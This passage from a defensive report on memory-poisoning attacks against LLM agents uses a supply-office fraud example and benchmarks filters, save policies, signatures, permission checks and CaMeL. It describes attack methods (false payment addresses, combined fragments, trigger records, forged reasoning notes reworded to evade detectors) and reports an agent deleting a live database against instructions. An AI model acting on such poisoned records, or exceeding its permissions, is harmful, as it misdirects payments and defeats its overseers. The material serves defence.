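If the agent saves 10,000 records a year and users must confirm each one, they face 40 confirmations every working day, and most people will soon approve them without reading. It makes more sense to require confirmation only for a few fields where an error would have serious consequences. Some content, such as permissions, shouldn't be open to confirmation at all. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* cites a finding that memory software records permissions nobody granted, even when there is no attack.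 A tired clerk could make such a permission official with one click.

### How well filters recognise poisoned text

Many products sold as protection against prompt injection are filters that scan incoming text. Dash and colleagues tested four of them on poisoned texts from MPBench. In the table, "explicit" attacks are strong-signal ones, such as hidden orders to save, and the others are weak-signal ones, such as plausible lies.

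| Filter | Share of attacks caught | False alarms on harmless text | Explicit attacks caught | Other attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 68% | 1% | 84% | 43% |
| CommandSans | 52% | 45% | 68% | 28% |
| PIGuard | 38% | 0.3% | 52% | 18% |
| DataFilter | 23% | 53% | 29% | 11% |

PromptArmor did best, but it uses a model with 70 billion parameters, far larger than the models the other three use. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, found an even wider gap between the two kinds of attack. With GPT-5.4 mini as its model, PromptArmor caught 85% of their attack emails when the emails gave orders and 6% when they made the same point politely. DataFilter caught no emails of either kind.

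Retraining the filters on memory poisoning barely helped. PIGuard's catch rate rose from 38% to 48%, but its false alarms rose from 0.3% to 5.3%. CommandSans caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms, but it still flagged 9% of harmless texts. PromptArmor got slightly worse, catching 62%. Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural, because a plausible lie contains nothing a filter can recognise.

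Even the best of these results looks weaker once attacks are rare. Suppose the supply agent considers 10,000 records in a year and 10 of them are poisoned:

- PromptArmor catches 68% of the 10 poisoned records, so about 7, and misses 3.
- It blocks 1% of the 9,990 harmless records, which is about 100.

Only 7 of some 107 alarms, or one in fifteen, are real, and the filter misses the other three attacks. A reviewer will mostly find genuine vendor news and may stop looking closely. If all ten attacks are plausible lies, the filter catches about 4 and misses 6. The missed attacks matter more than the caught ones, because one false address was enough to cost the base 60,000 dollars. A filter is still worth running because it takes few resources and removes the crudest attacks, but an office shouldn't treat a record as approved just because no alarm went off.

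### Why checking one record at a time fails

The benchmark by Gao and colleagues tests what happens when an attacker spreads or delays the harm. It contains 1,227 cases, which they checked by hand and ran on ten models, from small open ones to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The cases fall into three levels:

1. A single bad record. A vendor's message gives a false payment address, and the agent saves it.
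2. Harmless-looking pieces that combine. One message mentions that the vendor now has two accounts, another that the newer account clears payments faster, and a third gives its number.
3. A record that acts only on a trigger. A note says that orders in the last week of the financial year go to a different account, and it does nothing for the other 51 weeks.

The table below gives the later-action rate, which here means the share of later requests in which the agent's answer matched what the attacker wanted. The rate counts all attacks, including those that failed to get anything saved.

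| Defence at writing | Single bad record | Pieces that combine | Record with a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Consistency check | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| LLM as judge | 12% | 22% | 19% |
| Memory sanitisation | 8% | 30% | 37% |
| PromptGuard (injection filter) | 13% | 30% | 35% |
| Novelty filter | 41% | 20% | 54% |

The consistency check compares a new record with trusted ones and rejects it if it seems to overwrite or contradict them. It stopped about 90% of the otherwise successful attacks that used a single bad record, but only 56% of those that combined several pieces and 64% of those that used a trigger.

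A little notation shows why. Let h(R, q) be the harm done when the agent loads the set of records R for the request q. A write-time check has to judge each record as it arrives. With three pieces that combine,

h({r₁}, q) = h({r₂}, q) = h({r₃}, q) = 0, but h({r₁, r₂, r₃}, q) > 0.

The check finds nothing wrong, however accurately it judges each piece. It can compare the third piece with the two already in the store, but it won't find a contradiction, because a vendor with two accounts can have a number for each. Catching the attack would require working out what an agent might conclude from any combination of its records.

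A record with a trigger is harmless for almost every request q, and the check runs before the dangerous request is made. An office could ban all conditional records, but that would also block many useful notes, such as one that the loading dock closes at noon on Fridays.

The benchmark understates the drawbacks of these defences. Gao and colleagues set adjustable thresholds so that a filter would keep 85% of harmless records. At that rate, the supply agent would lose about 1,500 of its 10,000 records a year. Accuracy on ordinary tasks hardly fell, staying above 93% for every defence in the table except memory sanitisation, which was just below. But the consistency check and the novelty filter admitted the background information for those tasks without checking it, so their accuracy is a poor guide to how many harmless records they would reject. The attacks came from a fixed list, and an attacker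 who practises against the checks would probably do better.

The rates fell furthest, to 4%, 12% and 14%, when the consistency check and the novelty filter were combined with a rule that gives less weight to untrusted sources at retrieval. Unlike a write-time check, a check at retrieval can take into account the request and the other loaded records.

### Trust scores in medical-record agents

Some defences score each candidate record and save it if the score is high enough. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tried this on an agent that answers questions about patient records. They attacked it with MINJA, which is meant to make the agent confuse one patient with another.

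The first tests measured how well the attack works under more realistic conditions. With an empty memory, it produced the wrong patient's data in 62% of attempts on GPT-4o mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. When the memory already held six genuine records, including two about the patient in question, the rates fell to about 7% and 0%. They rose to 38% and 27% when the agent loaded ten records at a time instead of three.

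An office can therefore fill the store with verified records before the agent enters service and keep the number of records loaded per request low. But the experiment covered only one pair of patients, and the agent searched its memory by counting differences in spelling, which few current systems do. Genuine records also protect only the subjects they cover, so a vendor newly added to the register starts without that protection.

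The trust scores combined several signals, including scans for dangerous code and known attack phrases. Another signal was whether the agent's answers matched the correct ones, which a real office wouldn't have. With GPT-4o mini, the defence rejected all 23 candidate records, including the harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, and 54 of the accepted records were poisoned.

Sunil and colleagues call for careful calibration of the threshold, but judging by their results, calibration would not have helped. Gemini's accepted records all scored exactly 1.0, whether poisoned or harmless, and the rejected ones scored 0.4 or less, so no threshold could have separated the accepted poisoned records from the accepted harmless ones. Before relying on such a score, an office should ask to see its distribution for poisoned and harmless records side by side.

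### A checklist for an agent that reads email

Torres and colleagues built the closest published match to the supply office, an office assistant that handles email and calendar invitations. They attacked it in 16 scenarios, with five memory systems and four models. Without a defence, the agent saved the poisoned record to memory about 98% of the time. Agents that later loaded a poisoned record acted on it about 60% of the time.

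Their defence, AM-Sentry, puts a save policy in front of the store, in three levels of strictness. At the first, an LLM judge simply decides whether the record will be useful. This hardly helps, because a new payment address is very useful if true. At the second, the judge scores four properties between 0 and 1, and ordinary code calculates

usefulness U = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust
danger V = type × (1 − origin)

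and saves the record if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6. An instruction has type 1.0, contact information 0.1 and a fact 0. If the judge takes the fraudster's email for a message from a business partner (origin 0.5), treats the address as contact information and rates it essential with medium trust, then U = 0.8 and V = 0.05. The agent saves the address. Under this formula, in fact, contact information can never score above 0.1 for danger and a plain fact always scores 0, however doubtful its origin.

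The strictest level closes this gap with a seven-point checklist. If the judge finds that a record could harmfully change the agent's behaviour, the code rejects it outright. Otherwise, the code combines the scores for sensitivity, source, contradiction, instructions, verifiability and future use. A second judge then checks for signs that the email manipulated the first judge.

The strictest policy cut the write rate to an average of 15% on three of the four models, but the rate was still 77% on the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B. The defence therefore depends on how well the model judges what to save. Adding a second screen at retrieval reduced the end-to-end attack success rate to below 12% on the three stronger models and to 20% on Llama.

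The defence made the agents only slightly less useful. Torres and colleagues tested them on a simulated working week with 32 emails and calendar events, including changed deadlines and contact details. With the memory system A-MEM, most models' scores for correct answers fell by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent chose the right tool about as often as without the defence. Agents using ExpeL, a system that stores past action plans, lost more usefulness as the policy grew stricter. One simulated week is a short trial for an agent that should learn over months. The attackers also did not know about the defence.

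### A save policy for the supply-office agent

The supply office needs its agent to remember little, so it can use the stronger controls and add an LLM judge or a filter only where free text remains. Its policy could read as follows.

1. The agent's memory belongs to the supply office. Agents in other offices can neither read it nor write to it.
2. The store has four fields: preferred product (chosen from the stock catalogue), loading dock hours, cost code and delivery time in days. It has no field for free text.
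3. The agent never saves payment addresses, account numbers, spending limits, permissions or statements that staff may skip a check. It looks these up in the vendor register or the base's regulations each time.
4. Only a logged-in clerk can change the first three fields, by entering the value in a form that no link or document can fill in. The ordering system calculates delivery times from its own dates.
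5. The software, and not the model, records who entered each value, when, in which session and from what source. A value with several sources takes the label of the least trusted one. If the label is incomplete, the software does not save the value.
6. The form shows the old value beside the new one, along with any message that prompted the change. A second clerk confirms changes to cost codes.
7. The software deletes session summaries at the end of the session. Until then, it keeps the sender of each message in a separate field.
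8. The agent cannot write or edit skills, instruction files or settings. A member of staff drafts them, a filter scans them and a second person reviews them. A scan without an alarm does not replace the review.
9. The head of the supply office answers for the content of the store. Anyone who adds a field, connects a tool or changes the model first repeats the write tests.

Under this policy, the vendor's email leaves nothing in the store, because no field can hold an account number. The clerks spend a few minutes on the form whenever a preference changes, and the agent no longer improves its own procedures. The email can still mislead the agent on the Monday it arrives, because the agent reads it and fills in the order form in the same session. To prevent that first payment, the ordering tool has to take the address from the vendor register and ignore whatever the agent enters.

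## Protecting and re-checking what is already stored

A save policy covers only what the agent writes after it takes effect. An office that takes over an agent with a year of notes may find the false payment address already among them, and anyone who can open the database can change a record without going through the policy. The office therefore has to protect the store itself and check each record again when the agent loads it. Suppose the supply agent still keeps payment addresses in its notes, as it did before the new policy.

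### Separate stores

The safest arrangement is one database for each office, mission and classification level, with its own login and encryption key. An agent that buys unclassified goods then has no connection to the secret store, so a faulty search filter can't show it a secret record. Users within one office may need separate stores too. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group whose agent summarises the group's shared notes for one member and reveals another's unpublished work.

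A cheaper design keeps everyone's records in one database and filters them by owner. Lin and colleagues report that, in tests with synthetic users, splitting the store, filtering by owner and checking the owner of each returned record all stopped leaks between users. But a filter has to cover every way of accessing the database. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues tested MemClaw, a memory service in commercial use, in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). It kept different customers' records separate, but an agent could read records belonging to the same customer's other agents by requesting them by ID number. The operator fixed the fault during the study.

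Records that software derives from other records are another weak point. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a memory system that extracted facts from one user's records and saved them without an owner, so everyone could read them. The developers caught the mistake before it exposed any outside user. An office can test for such faults by planting a marked record for one user, waiting for the software to summarise it, and trying to reach it as another user by search and by ID.

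*Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) puts the check at one central point that every retrieval must pass through. In 450 trials, no agent could retrieve another agent's private records. According to the paper, this controls who can read a record but does not stop a malicious agent from sharing a false one.

A record that combines several sources must take the lowest trust level and the highest classification among them. A summary of a secret delivery schedule and a vendor's email is therefore secret but no more reliable than the email. Staff shouldn't mistake the "secret" marking for a sign that someone has verified the content.

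### Access, encryption and expiry

The agent shouldn't have the database password. It should pass each proposed record to a small memory service, the only component that can write to the store. The service can add records but can't change or delete them. A correction becomes a new version that points to the old one, so staff can restore the earlier version if they need to.

The save policy already bars the agent from changing its instruction files, skills and settings. But Cisco's MemoryTrap ran with the user's permissions, so making these files read-only for the agent is not enough if the user can still edit them. An administrator's account should own them.

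Encryption stops a thief from reading a stolen disk or backup, but it does not protect against false records, because the memory service decrypts true and false records alike.

An expiry date limits the damage from a falsehood that the other controls have missed. If payment addresses expire after 30 days and the office orders every Monday, the fraudster receives five payments (25,000 dollars) instead of twelve. But if each note the agent saves about a successful order gets a fresh 30 days, the false address never expires. A derived record therefore has to take the earliest expiry date among its sources.

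### A record format that exposes tampering

The table below shows a possible format for one memory record, using the vendor's true account.

| Field | Example | Who or what sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 42 | Memory service |
| Content | Vendor 118: account ending in 3301 | Clerk, through a form |
| Source | Vendor register, entry 118 | Memory service, from the channel the content came through |
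| Writer | Clerk 7 | Login system |
| Time | 3 March, 09:14 | Memory service |
| Approval | Clerk 12, confirmation 508 | Log of the confirmation screen |
| Expiry | 2 April | Memory service, by type of content |
| Hash of the previous record | a90b | Memory service |
| Signature | (a long string) | Memory service, with a secret key |

The model must not fill in the approval field, because it can invent permissions, a problem that *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) also describes. *MemLineage* uses a similar format and adds a list of the records that influenced the new one, with a weight for each.

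A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string. The same text always gives the same string, and changing one digit gives a completely different one. A keyed hash also requires a secret key. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, signs records with a keyed hash called HMAC-SHA256:

signature = HMAC_K(content ‖ session ‖ time)

K is the key, and ‖ joins the fields into one text. The service should also sign all the other fields in the format above, or a fraudster could extend the expiry date unnoticed.

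The records also form a chain, because each contains the hash of the one before it. In this invented example, the hashes are cut to four characters:

| Record | Content | Hash of the previous record | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Loading dock closes at noon on Fridays | 7c1e | a90b |
| 42 | Vendor 118: account ending in 3301 | a90b | 5d27 |
| 43 | Office prefers coated gloves | 5d27 | e4f8 |

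Suppose a fraudster can write to the database but doesn't have the key.

1. He edits record 42 and replaces 3301 with his own account, 8846. The service recomputes the signature from the changed text and gets a different result from the stored one.
2. He deletes record 42 instead. The signatures on 41 and 43 are still valid, so they reveal nothing. But record 43 contains the hash 5d27, and the record now before it has the hash a90b.
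3. He inserts a record between 42 and 43. He can't sign a new one. If he copies an old record that has a valid signature, the previous hash in the copy doesn't match its new position.

The chain alone doesn't show when its newest records are missing. If the fraudster deletes record 43, the last one, no later record holds a hash that would expose the deletion. If he replaces the whole database with last month's backup, the old chain is still consistent. The service therefore has to copy the newest hash regularly to a separate system that he can't reach. Legitimate deletions would break the chain, so *MemLineage* adds a signed entry that names the deleted record and gives the reason.

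Sharma recommends keeping the key in a secrets manager or dedicated hardware, never in application code. Anyone who can check a keyed hash can also forge one, because both tasks use the same key. *MemLineage* avoids this with public-key signatures, where each writer signs with a private key and everyone else can only check the signature. In Sharma's design, replacing the key invalidates all older records. An office could sign them again, but it would have to review them first, or it might sign a record that someone had tampered with.

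Sharma's system and *MemLineage* are research software with published tests. Other designs are still only proposals. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, suggests also signing the embedding, the list of numbers that a search uses to find a record. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) drafts a common format for logs of agents' actions. MemClaw, a commercial service, has measured results for tracing sources but not for signatures. Margalit and colleagues reconstructed all 50 of their test chains, each with four steps of derivation, and found the correct writer every time.

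### A valid signature on a false record

The fraudster doesn't need access to the database if he can send an email. The agent reads it and saves the account ending in 8846. The service then signs the record and adds it to the chain. The signature is valid, but it proves only that the service wrote the record and that nobody has changed it since.

Sharma tested this distinction on a company assistant with 15 false policy entries, such as a wrong spending limit. Without a defence, the assistant gave the attacker's answer in 93% to 100% of cases. Signature checks cut this rate to 0% when the attacker wrote to the database directly, but it stayed at 93% to 100% when a legitimate user got the entry saved in the normal way. In *MemLineage*'s scripted tests, signatures alone stopped one of three attacks. These results follow almost directly from the design, so they mainly confirm its logic.

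Knowing where a record came from doesn't show whether the record is true either. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) compared a method that traces claims to known false sources with a grader that judges the statements themselves. The two always agreed on a Qwen model's output, but the tracing method missed 1,524 false statements in a Llama model's output.

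Sharma offers a statistical defence against signed falsehoods. The system finds the 20 most relevant records, draws five at random, answers the question from those five, and repeats this until it has five answers. A judge model groups the answers by meaning, and the majority wins. A single false record has a 5 in 20 chance of being in any one draw. In the worst case it determines every answer it touches, so it wins if it appears in at least three of the five draws:

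10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.104

The attack can therefore succeed at most 10.4% of the time, and it succeeded in 8.0% of 450 trials. With two false records the limit rises to 40%, and with three to 68%. The supply agent's own notes about successful orders could bring the number of false records to three without any help from the fraudster. The method also requires five answers instead of one, and it lowered the share of correct answers to harmless questions from 90% to 85%.

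Another approach ranks records by both relevance and trust, so that untrusted ones tend to rank lower. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested it on Aegis, his own open-source memory system. When plain false statements made up 1.2% of the store, the share of correct answers fell from 85% to 30%. At the default setting, a trusted record could outrank an untrusted one only if its relevance score was at most 0.175 lower, but the false statements had gained 0.32 in relevance just by resembling the expected questions.

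Giving trust more weight raised accuracy from 32% to 70% in a test where most untrusted records were harmless. But when the correct answers came from untrusted sources, accuracy fell to 4%. An untrusted record lost 0.245 points for its source, and relevance could add at most 0.45 points, so the record needed a relevance score about 0.54 higher, on a scale of 0 to 1, to outrank a trusted one. A supply office would have the same problem, because news about delivery dates and prices nearly always comes from vendors.

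### Checking a record before the agent uses it

A better check compares the record with a source that the attacker doesn't control. On the second Monday, the agent asks its store about vendor 118 and gets the account ending in 8846. The record gives an email as its source, the agent as its writer and an expiry date 23 days away. Before the model sees the record, ordinary code runs these checks:

1. Owner and classification. The record belongs to the supply office and is unclassified, so it passes.
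2. Signature and chain. The agent saved the record in the normal way and nobody has changed it, so it passes.
3. Expiry and version. The record is still valid and has no newer version, so it passes.
4. Authoritative source. The code looks up vendor 118 in the vendor register and finds the account ending in 3301. The record fails.

The service then quarantines the record, so the agent can no longer load it but investigators can. It alerts the head of the office and gives the agent the account from the register. Discarding the record would protect this order, but nobody would learn of the attack. If the office requires approval for payment addresses, it could also have rejected the record because its approval field was empty.

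If the vendor isn't in the register, the order has to wait, because relying on the agent's notes instead would let a fraudster succeed by inventing a vendor. If the real vendor has changed banks and the register is out of date, the check rejects a true record. Someone then has to confirm the change and update the register, but that delay is much less harmful than making twelve payments to a stranger.

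The register can be wrong too, for instance if a clerk has updated it from the same fraudulent email. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, therefore lets an agent act on a value from outside only with either two independent trusted sources, such as an internal register and a confirmation from the bank, or the user's fresh approval for that exact action. Copies of one claim don't count as independent sources. In tests on eight models, no attack got past this rule in 192 attempts of each type, while a defence that scored the content of records let through 68% of attacks that disguised their origin. The guarantee holds only if the software labels every source correctly.

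Louck also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the origin labels, attacks succeeded as often as with no defence. Removing the hash-chained log of decisions changed nothing, so the log helps investigators but doesn't block attacks.

In tests of *MemLineage* on six combinations of a banking task and an attack, refusing suspicious payments blocked all six attacks, and the agent completed four of the tasks. When the software instead replaced the suspicious recipient or amount with the value from a trusted bill, it still blocked all six attacks, and the agent completed five tasks. The testers supplied the correct values, which a real office would have to get from its own records.

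Some stored preferences, such as which gloves an office prefers, can't be checked against a register. For such records, Torres and colleagues use an LLM judge to assess relevance and the trustworthiness of the source, and to look for hidden instructions and contradictions. The judge can catch a preference that contradicts the current request, but it can't determine which of two plausible preferences is genuine, so a clerk should confirm any that affect spending.

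When a record passes the check, the system adds it and its source to the context, marked as data. *MemLineage* places each record between markers that show its trust level. Since a model can ignore these markers, a payment should never depend on them alone.

### Forged records of the agent's own reasoning

Some agents also store notes about their past decisions and checks, and these notes can't be compared with a vendor register. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called FARMA that forges such notes. In the supply office, a forged note might record that the agent had already verified the vendor's new account, and the agent would then skip that check.

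FARMA assumes the attacker can write to the store, for example through a compromised plug-in, and label forged notes as the agent's own verified work. The attacker first plants three notes that record a check as complete, avoiding suspicious words such as "skip". The attacker then adds ten more rounds of notes that cite the earlier ones as precedent. The repetition makes the agent more likely to load a forgery. It also defeats defences that look for unusual records, because the forgeries become the majority.

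The attacker writes to the store directly, so the results measure how often the agent later acts on the written entry once the write has succeeded. An agent that imports medical records skipped validation in all 50 trials on each of three models. With GPT-4o mini, the rate was 52% for a question-answering agent and 48% for an online shopping agent.

Karamchandani and colleagues attribute the lower rates to competing evidence, because the second agent had two relevant passages and the third had three product listings. This suggests that a model with better information is somewhat less likely to follow a poisoned memory. But the tasks differed in other ways too, and about half the attacks still worked, so ordinary code should compare a payment address with the register.

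Their defence, SENTINEL, has five layers. The first four look for forbidden words, label the source, reject sources that are too untrusted and search for known attack patterns. The fifth, the Reasoning Guard, gives each note a score from 0 to 1 on five signals:

- s₁: the note comes from outside but reads like the agent's internal log
- s₂: it cites more earlier runs than the store contains
- s₃: it is full of stock phrases typical of forgeries
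- s₄: it claims a perfect record over many runs
- s₅: it opens like a known forgery

The guard rejects a note if the average of its five signals is above 0.5, so at least three must contribute. SENTINEL cut FARMA's success rate to 0% for the medical and shopping agents and to 6% for the question-answering agent, and it rejected none of 326 harmless notes. With no successes in 50 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. In the medical tests, the attack succeeded every time when the guard was removed, while removing any other layer made no difference.

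An attacker who knows the signals can avoid them. Karamchandani and colleagues found that SENTINEL gave little protection against reworded forgeries. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) measured the effect and also tested other kinds of defence. The last column shows how often the agent could still skip a check it had actually done.

| Defence | Reworded attack succeeds, GPT-4o | Reworded attack succeeds, Llama 3.1 8B | Legitimate skips preserved, GPT-4o |
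|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 100% |
| SENTINEL | 99% | 43% | 67% |
| Filter for unusual notes | 85% | 43% | 100% |
| Signatures | 99% | 44% | 100% |
| Always repeating the check | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Proof-of-Execution Memory | 0% | 0% | 100% |

An LLM that knew SENTINEL's signals needed only one batch of eight notes to produce a working forgery against each of three models. SENTINEL also blocked a third of the legitimate skips, because some of the genuine notes in this test read like audit logs. The 326 harmless notes in the original test probably included few such notes. Rahman and Kim conclude that more capable models are easier to deceive in this way because they understand hints better. But they tested only three models, all from 2024, so their results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

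Their own defence ignores the wording of the notes. Whenever the agent's trusted software carries out a check, it adds an entry to a separate log, which it protects with a keyed hash chain. If the agent later tries to skip the check, the software searches the log for the same check on the same subject and runs the check if it finds no entry. A simpler version, which ignored the subject and the hash chain, failed because it accepted a forged entry and a genuine entry for a different subject. Searching a log of 1,000 entries takes about 1.5 milliseconds.

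The log protects only the decisions that developers connect to it, and an entry stays valid indefinitely unless they add an expiry date. A vendor whose account the office verified in March may use a different one by June. An office should also record the result of each check, because Rahman and Kim's entries contain the action, the subject and the step but no outcome. Without it, a telephone call that exposed a fraud would count the same as one that confirmed the account.

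## Limiting what a poisoned memory can make the agent do

No control on writing or storage catches every false record, so an office also has to consider what its agent could do with one, which depends mostly on the agent's permissions. An agent that can only draft order forms will at worst produce a wrong draft, but the supply agent can pay a stranger 5,000 dollars every Monday. A false record can also change how an agent carries out a task, not just the values it enters in a form. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) describes attacks in which a stored policy makes an agent pick a different tool or reorder its steps in later, harmless tasks. The agent can return to this behavior after being corrected. Separating memory by role reduced these attacks but did not eliminate them.

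### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that uses its own permissions on an outsider's behalf. Norm Hardy named the problem in a 1988 article about a compiler, a program that translates source code. The compiler had permission to write in a folder that also held billing records. A user without that permission told it to save output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records. The user had not stolen a password, and every permission check had worked as designed.

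The supply agent is open to the same trick. The fraudster has no login for the ordering system but can use a false note about a payment address to misdirect the agent, which does. The system accepts the agent's order because it checks only whether the caller may place orders. An office can limit the damage from any trick by taking permissions away from the agent. It can also track where each value in a call came from, so that software can refuse a payment that relies on information from an outsider.

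### Fewest permissions, checked at every call

Under the rule of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions it needs for its current task. Written instructions can't replace these limits, because an agent may not follow them. In *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, Mahmood (2026) reports that an agent from the start-up Replit deleted a live database in July 2025 although the user had told it not to. A login without permission to delete would have prevented this whatever the model did.

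For an order of gloves, the supply agent needs very little:

| Tool | Permission during the order | Check before each call |
|---|---|---|
| Stock list and vendor register | Read | The request comes from a logged-in clerk |
| Mailbox | Read | The search covers only vendors in the register |
| Order form | Submit one order | Product and vendor match the clerk's request, the account matches the register and the total is at most 5,000 dollars |
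| Outgoing email, changes to the register, other offices' files | None | The tool is not available |

Ordinary code has to make these checks at every call, because a permission that was harmless at the start of a task may not be harmless after the agent has read an email. Progent, the defence that restricts tool calls from outside the model, works this way. According to *CapLite* (2026), Progent generates a policy from the user's request, always allows certain read-only tools, checks each call before it runs and updates the policy after every successful call. These updates let the agent handle tasks that unfold step by step, but an attacker can target the updates. The office should therefore fix its rules on money in advance and exclude them from automatic updates.

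Limits of this kind have held up comparatively well against attackers who adapt. In one *AutoDojo* test, rewritten attacks got past four of five defences that had stopped nearly all fixed attacks. The exception was Progent. *AutoDojo* also found that attacks succeed far more often when the user doesn't specify the action. The software can check a tool call against "Order twenty boxes of coated gloves from vendor 118", but almost any action could be part of "Deal with this morning's mail".

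An office can test its permission checks separately from the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserts the malicious tool call directly into the agent's run, as if an attacker had already manipulated the model, and checks whether the surrounding software stops it. The result doesn't depend on how well the current model resists manipulation, so it remains useful when the supplier replaces the model.

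Least privilege cannot stop an agent that must pay vendors from paying the wrong account, because that payment uses the same permission as a correct one. The check against the vendor register covers payment addresses, but many other values have no register to compare them with.

### Separate readers, closed connections and caps

Another way to protect the agent's permissions is to keep outside text away from the model that uses them. The software developer Simon Willison proposed a design for this in 2023, called the dual-LLM pattern. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the privileged model handles the quarantined model's output only by reference. For example, it can tell the software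 to display "email summary 1" without seeing the summary.

In the supply office, the quarantined model would read the vendor's email and return a price and a delivery date. An instruction hidden in the email could not make the privileged model call a tool, because the email's text never reaches that model. But it could still change the values the quarantined model returns. If the plan also calls for payment details, the quarantined model may return the fraudster's account, and the privileged model will pass it on without seeing it.

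Limits on outgoing connections make stolen data harder to send. In the ChatGPT and travel-assistant attacks described earlier, the agent leaked data by requesting a web address that contained it. If the supply agent's computer can reach only the ordering system, the mail server and the model, such a request fails. The mail server must also limit recipients, or the agent could email the data out.

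The 5,000-dollar limit applies to a single order, so an agent that places 100 orders in a morning can still spend 500,000 dollars. A rate cap of, say, two orders a day prevents that. It doesn't stop one false payment each Monday, so the office also needs a cap on the total paid to any new account. If that cap is 5,000 dollars until the vendor has confirmed receipt by telephone, on the number in the original contract, the base loses one payment instead of twelve. The ordering system has to keep the count, because an agent that counted its own payments would rely on the same memory that the attacker has poisoned.

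### Where human approval fails

Many products ask a person for approval before the agent does anything consequential. GitHub's Copilot Chat, for instance, runs read-only tools on its own but needs the user's approval for others (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*). Approval can stop an attack, but people who have approved many harmless requests tend to stop reading them. Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email in March 2025 when he was tired from jet lag. One expert's mistake doesn't give an error rate, but it shows that training alone won't solve the problem.

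Even an alert approver can rely on the wrong information, like the clerk who asked the agent itself about an unfamiliar account number. The approval screen should therefore show the actual tool call beside the register entry and leave out the agent's explanation. Approval is a safeguard only when the person can see an action's effects and knowingly accepts them. In Cisco's MemoryTrap, the user's approval to install some packages also let through a script that rewrote the agent's memory. In the attack on Gemini, an everyday reply counted as consent.

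It helps to ask the user fewer, better questions. Kolluri and colleagues describe an email with a to-do list of ten items, each of which needs a consequential tool call. The user has to answer ten times if the software asks about every call, but only once if they can endorse the email, which means declaring its content trusted. Endorsement is also riskier, because a clerk who endorses an email for its delivery date may be endorsing its payment address too. The office should limit each endorsement to one value and one tool, as PerMIT does with confirmations.

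Kolluri and colleagues measured how often agents have to ask a person for approval, assuming that the person would approve the flagged calls in harmless tasks. Their results show how much work approval creates, but not how often people approve a call they should reject.

### Information-flow control

Information-flow control labels every piece of data, and ordinary code blocks actions that depend on data with the wrong label. Researchers developed the method for conventional software in the 1970s. It doesn't depend on whether a text looks suspicious, so it treats a plausible false statement the same way as an obvious malicious command.

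A label usually has two parts. One records how trustworthy the data is and the other who may read it. When the software produces a new value z from two values x and y, z gets the lower trust level, as in the rule for saved summaries, and only people who may read both inputs may read it:

trust(z) = min(trust(x), trust(y))

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose the clerk's request is trusted and readable by the supply and finance offices, while a vendor's email is untrusted and readable by the supply office and the motor pool. An order form based on both is untrusted, and only the supply office may read it. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, apply the rule to anything an LLM derives from labelled text.

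Before a tool call, the code compares the labels with the tool's policy. Kolluri and colleagues use two basic policies. The decision to take an action with consequences, such as a payment, must be based only on trusted data, and the action's sensitive arguments must also be trusted. A tool that sends data out may also run if every recipient is allowed to read that data. Calls without consequences, such as looking up the date, are always allowed.

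Labels also have to account for data that influences a decision. Suppose a plan orders 20 units but doubles the order to 40 if a vendor's email announces a shortage. Even if the number 40 comes from the clerk's trusted request, the vendor has influenced the choice between 20 and 40. The software therefore applies the email's label to every step that depends on whether the email announces a shortage.

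Information-flow control works best on top of least privilege, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends. The same paper notes that it is harder to apply to an LLM than to conventional software, which keeps its variables apart, because an LLM reads its context as one stream of tokens. If the agent loads ten records and one is untrusted, the strict rule makes everything the model writes afterwards untrusted, including the clerk's order.

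### CaMeL and the tasks it gives up

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, avoids this by combining labels with the dual-LLM pattern. An order for gloves would run like this:

1. The privileged model sees the clerk's request and the list of tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that searches the mailbox, extracts the price and submits the order.
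2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the email in a variable and labels it with its source and permitted readers.
3. The quarantined model extracts the price from the email. The interpreter gives the price the email's label.
4. Before the interpreter submits the order, it checks the labels of all arguments against the policy for that tool. If the policy forbids the call, the interpreter blocks it or asks the clerk.

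The privileged model writes the program before anyone opens the email, so the email can't add a step. The email can still influence which of the program's branches runs.

When *SecureClaw* (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, none of 629 attacks succeeded, the lowest rate in the comparison. But CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, a rival system that lets the agent choose its next step as it goes.

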